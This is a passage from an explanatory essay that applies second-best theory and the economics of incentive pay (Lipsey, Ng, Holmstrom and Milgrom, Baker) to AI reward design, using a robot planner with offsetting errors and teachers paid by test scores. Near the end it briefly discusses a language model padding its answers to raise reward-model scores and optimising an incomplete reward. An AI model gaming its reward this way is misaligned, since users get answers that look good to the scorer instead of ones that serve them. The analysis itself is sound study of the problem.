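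The same thing can happen inside a planner. Suppose the parcel robot can use a back corridor, which takes 60 seconds, or cross the lobby, which takes 70. Its world model estimates the corridor correctly but underestimates the lobby by 20 seconds because it leaves out the crowd. Its planning cost wrongly adds 15 seconds to the lobby, bringing that estimate to 65. The robot takes whichever route looks faster, so it correctly chooses the corridor. If the planning cost were corrected, the lobby estimate would fall to 50 seconds and the robot would choose the slower route.

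| Errors corrected | Estimate for the lobby | Route taken | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65 s | Corridor | 60 s |
| Planning cost only | 50 s | Lobby | 70 s |
| World model only | 85 s | Corridor | 60 s |
| Both | 70 s | Corridor | 60 s |

Correcting the planning cost makes the robot take the slower route, but correcting the world model instead does no harm, even though it leaves the robot's estimate less accurate than it was at the start.

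If two errors e₁ and e₂ add up, correcting the second changes the total error from e₁ + e₂ to e₁. The total grows in magnitude only when e₂ has the opposite sign to e₁ and is less than twice its size. If the errors are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, this happens in about 35% of cases. Even so, the correction halves the mean squared error.

But errors in a working system are often related. An engineer who adjusted the lobby penalty until the robot chose sensible routes would have unknowingly made the penalty compensate for the world model's mistake. Training two components together or searching for the best reward for a limited agent can have the same effect. In each case, one part has been fitted to the faults of another, so the probability that repairing only one of them does harm is much higher than 35%.

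### How far the second-best theorem reaches

The theorem is a mathematical result that also applies outside economics. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2020) separates the proof from its economic interpretation and shows how to apply it to other problems, including abstract questions about which moral and political principles to adopt.

But the theorem shows only that harm is possible, not how often it occurs or how large it is, and it gives no reason to leave a known fault alone. In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, Schwarz questions the popular claim that Lipsey and Lancaster proved that one shouldn't get as close to an ideal as possible. If improving one component always helps, whatever state the others are in, a partial repair can't hurt. The robot's planner doesn't meet this condition, because the value of a correct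 penalty depends on whether the world model is right.

Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, describes the result as purely negative: governments should not use the conditions for a perfect economy as a guide to piecemeal reform. He rejects the reading that they should do nothing until someone has calculated the best achievable state of the whole economy, and says he would never have given policy advice if he believed it.

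Lipsey disagrees with the economist Yew-Kwang Ng about what to do in near-total ignorance. Suppose an official could raise or lower a tax slightly but has no idea which would help. If welfare follows a curve that bends downwards, a step in the wrong direction lowers welfare more than a step in the right direction raises it. With an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 2, the average result is a loss of 0.5, so Lipsey would leave the tax where it is. Ng would apply the rule for a perfect economy. Lipsey accepts Ng's proof for an economy that starts out perfect and is then disturbed, but points out that no real official works in such an economy.

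Engineers are usually better placed than this official because they can run the whole system with and without the repair and count delivered parcels. They therefore have less need for a theorem about what can't be inferred from the parts, though the need grows when such tests are expensive or when the repair is meant for situations that haven't come up yet.

Lipsey also makes an argument that is closer to the case of the worm-eating bird. The perfect economy is a static ideal in which technology is fixed. He thinks many of the supposed distortions drive innovation, so removing them could slow growth even if it improved the use of today's resources. Similarly, a reward for novelty looks like a distortion if we consider only which policy is best, and not how the agent will find a better one.

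### How a measure responds to effort

Economists who study pay have asked what makes a measure worth rewarding. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents prefer a fixed salary because they expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests don't assess.

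Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right even when the test measures basic skills perfectly. Let B₁ be the value of a little more effort on basic skills and B₂ the value of a little more effort on everything else. For each unit of effort that a bonus adds to basic skills, suppose the teacher takes k units away from the rest. With an error-free test, the best bonus rate is

B₁ − k · B₂

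If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and k is 0.4, the best rate is only 0.2. If k is 0.6, the best rate is −0.2, so the school would do better to discourage work that is valuable and perfectly measured.

In their clearest result, a builder is renovating a house. Finishing on time is easy to measure, while care and helpful advice are not, and a job done without any care is worthless. The builder doesn't mind working a certain number of hours and will divide them as the owner asks. With a fixed fee, the owner gets some of both. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder puts all the effort into finishing on time, which makes the job worthless.

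*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) generalizes the problem. If pay depends on anything other than the employer's actual objective, incentives will usually fall short of the best possible, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. How far short depends on how similarly the measure and the objective respond to what the worker does. A measure can track the objective's level closely and still respond quite differently to the worker's actions.

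A simple model with invented numbers shows the difference. A teacher can spend time on good teaching, which raises pupils' real learning by 1 unit per hour, or on test drill, which adds nothing to it. Spending t hours on either activity takes t²/2 units of effort. The school picks a measure and pays the teacher for it at whatever rate works out best.

| Measure | Correlation with learning across classes | Rise per hour of teaching | Rise per hour of drill | Share of the possible gain achieved |
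|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' income | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Standard test | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 20% |
| Short oral exam | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 80% |

The better these measures correlate with learning, the less useful they are as targets. Parents' income predicts which classes will do well, but teaching doesn't change it. The standard test tracks learning closely as long as nobody is paid for the scores, because classes differ mainly in their pupils. The oral exam is a noisy measure of what a class has learned, but its scores rise mostly because pupils have learned more.

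The last column is the squared cosine of the angle between two lists of responses, (1, 0) for learning and, for instance, (1, 2) for the standard test. Karwowski and colleagues used the same kind of angle to compare rewards. The pay rate also matters. The school gets its 20% by paying 0.2 per point on the standard test. If it paid 1 per point, the teacher would spend one hour teaching and two drilling, which would cost 2.5 in effort and produce learning worth 1.

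A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is similar to the correlation column. To find out how the scores respond when the policy changes its answers, a developer has to change an answer, for example by adding a paragraph of padding, and score the result.

### Where the comparison with pay breaks down

Noise is more important than the table suggests. People dislike uncertain pay, so in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model an employer has to compensate them with an amount that grows with the variance of the measure. With enough noise, the oral exam's share would fall from 80% to 20%, no better than an error-free standard test. An AI system doesn't need to be compensated for risk, but noise slows its learning. A learning agent also has to discover by trial and error how each activity affects the measure, which the teacher in the model knows from the start.

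The builder's fixed fee works only because he does decent work without a bonus. An untrained robot would move at random without its reward. A language model that already answers questions fairly well before reinforcement learning is more like the builder. If its reward covers only some of what users want, a short training run or none at all may be better than a long one.

The responses in the table also cover only activities that teachers have thought of. Drill may raise oral exam scores so little because nobody has yet worked out how to drill for them. If an hour of some new drill raised the score by 3 instead of 0.5, the exam's share of the possible gain would fall from 80% to 10%, although its correlation with learning in the old records would still be 0.4.
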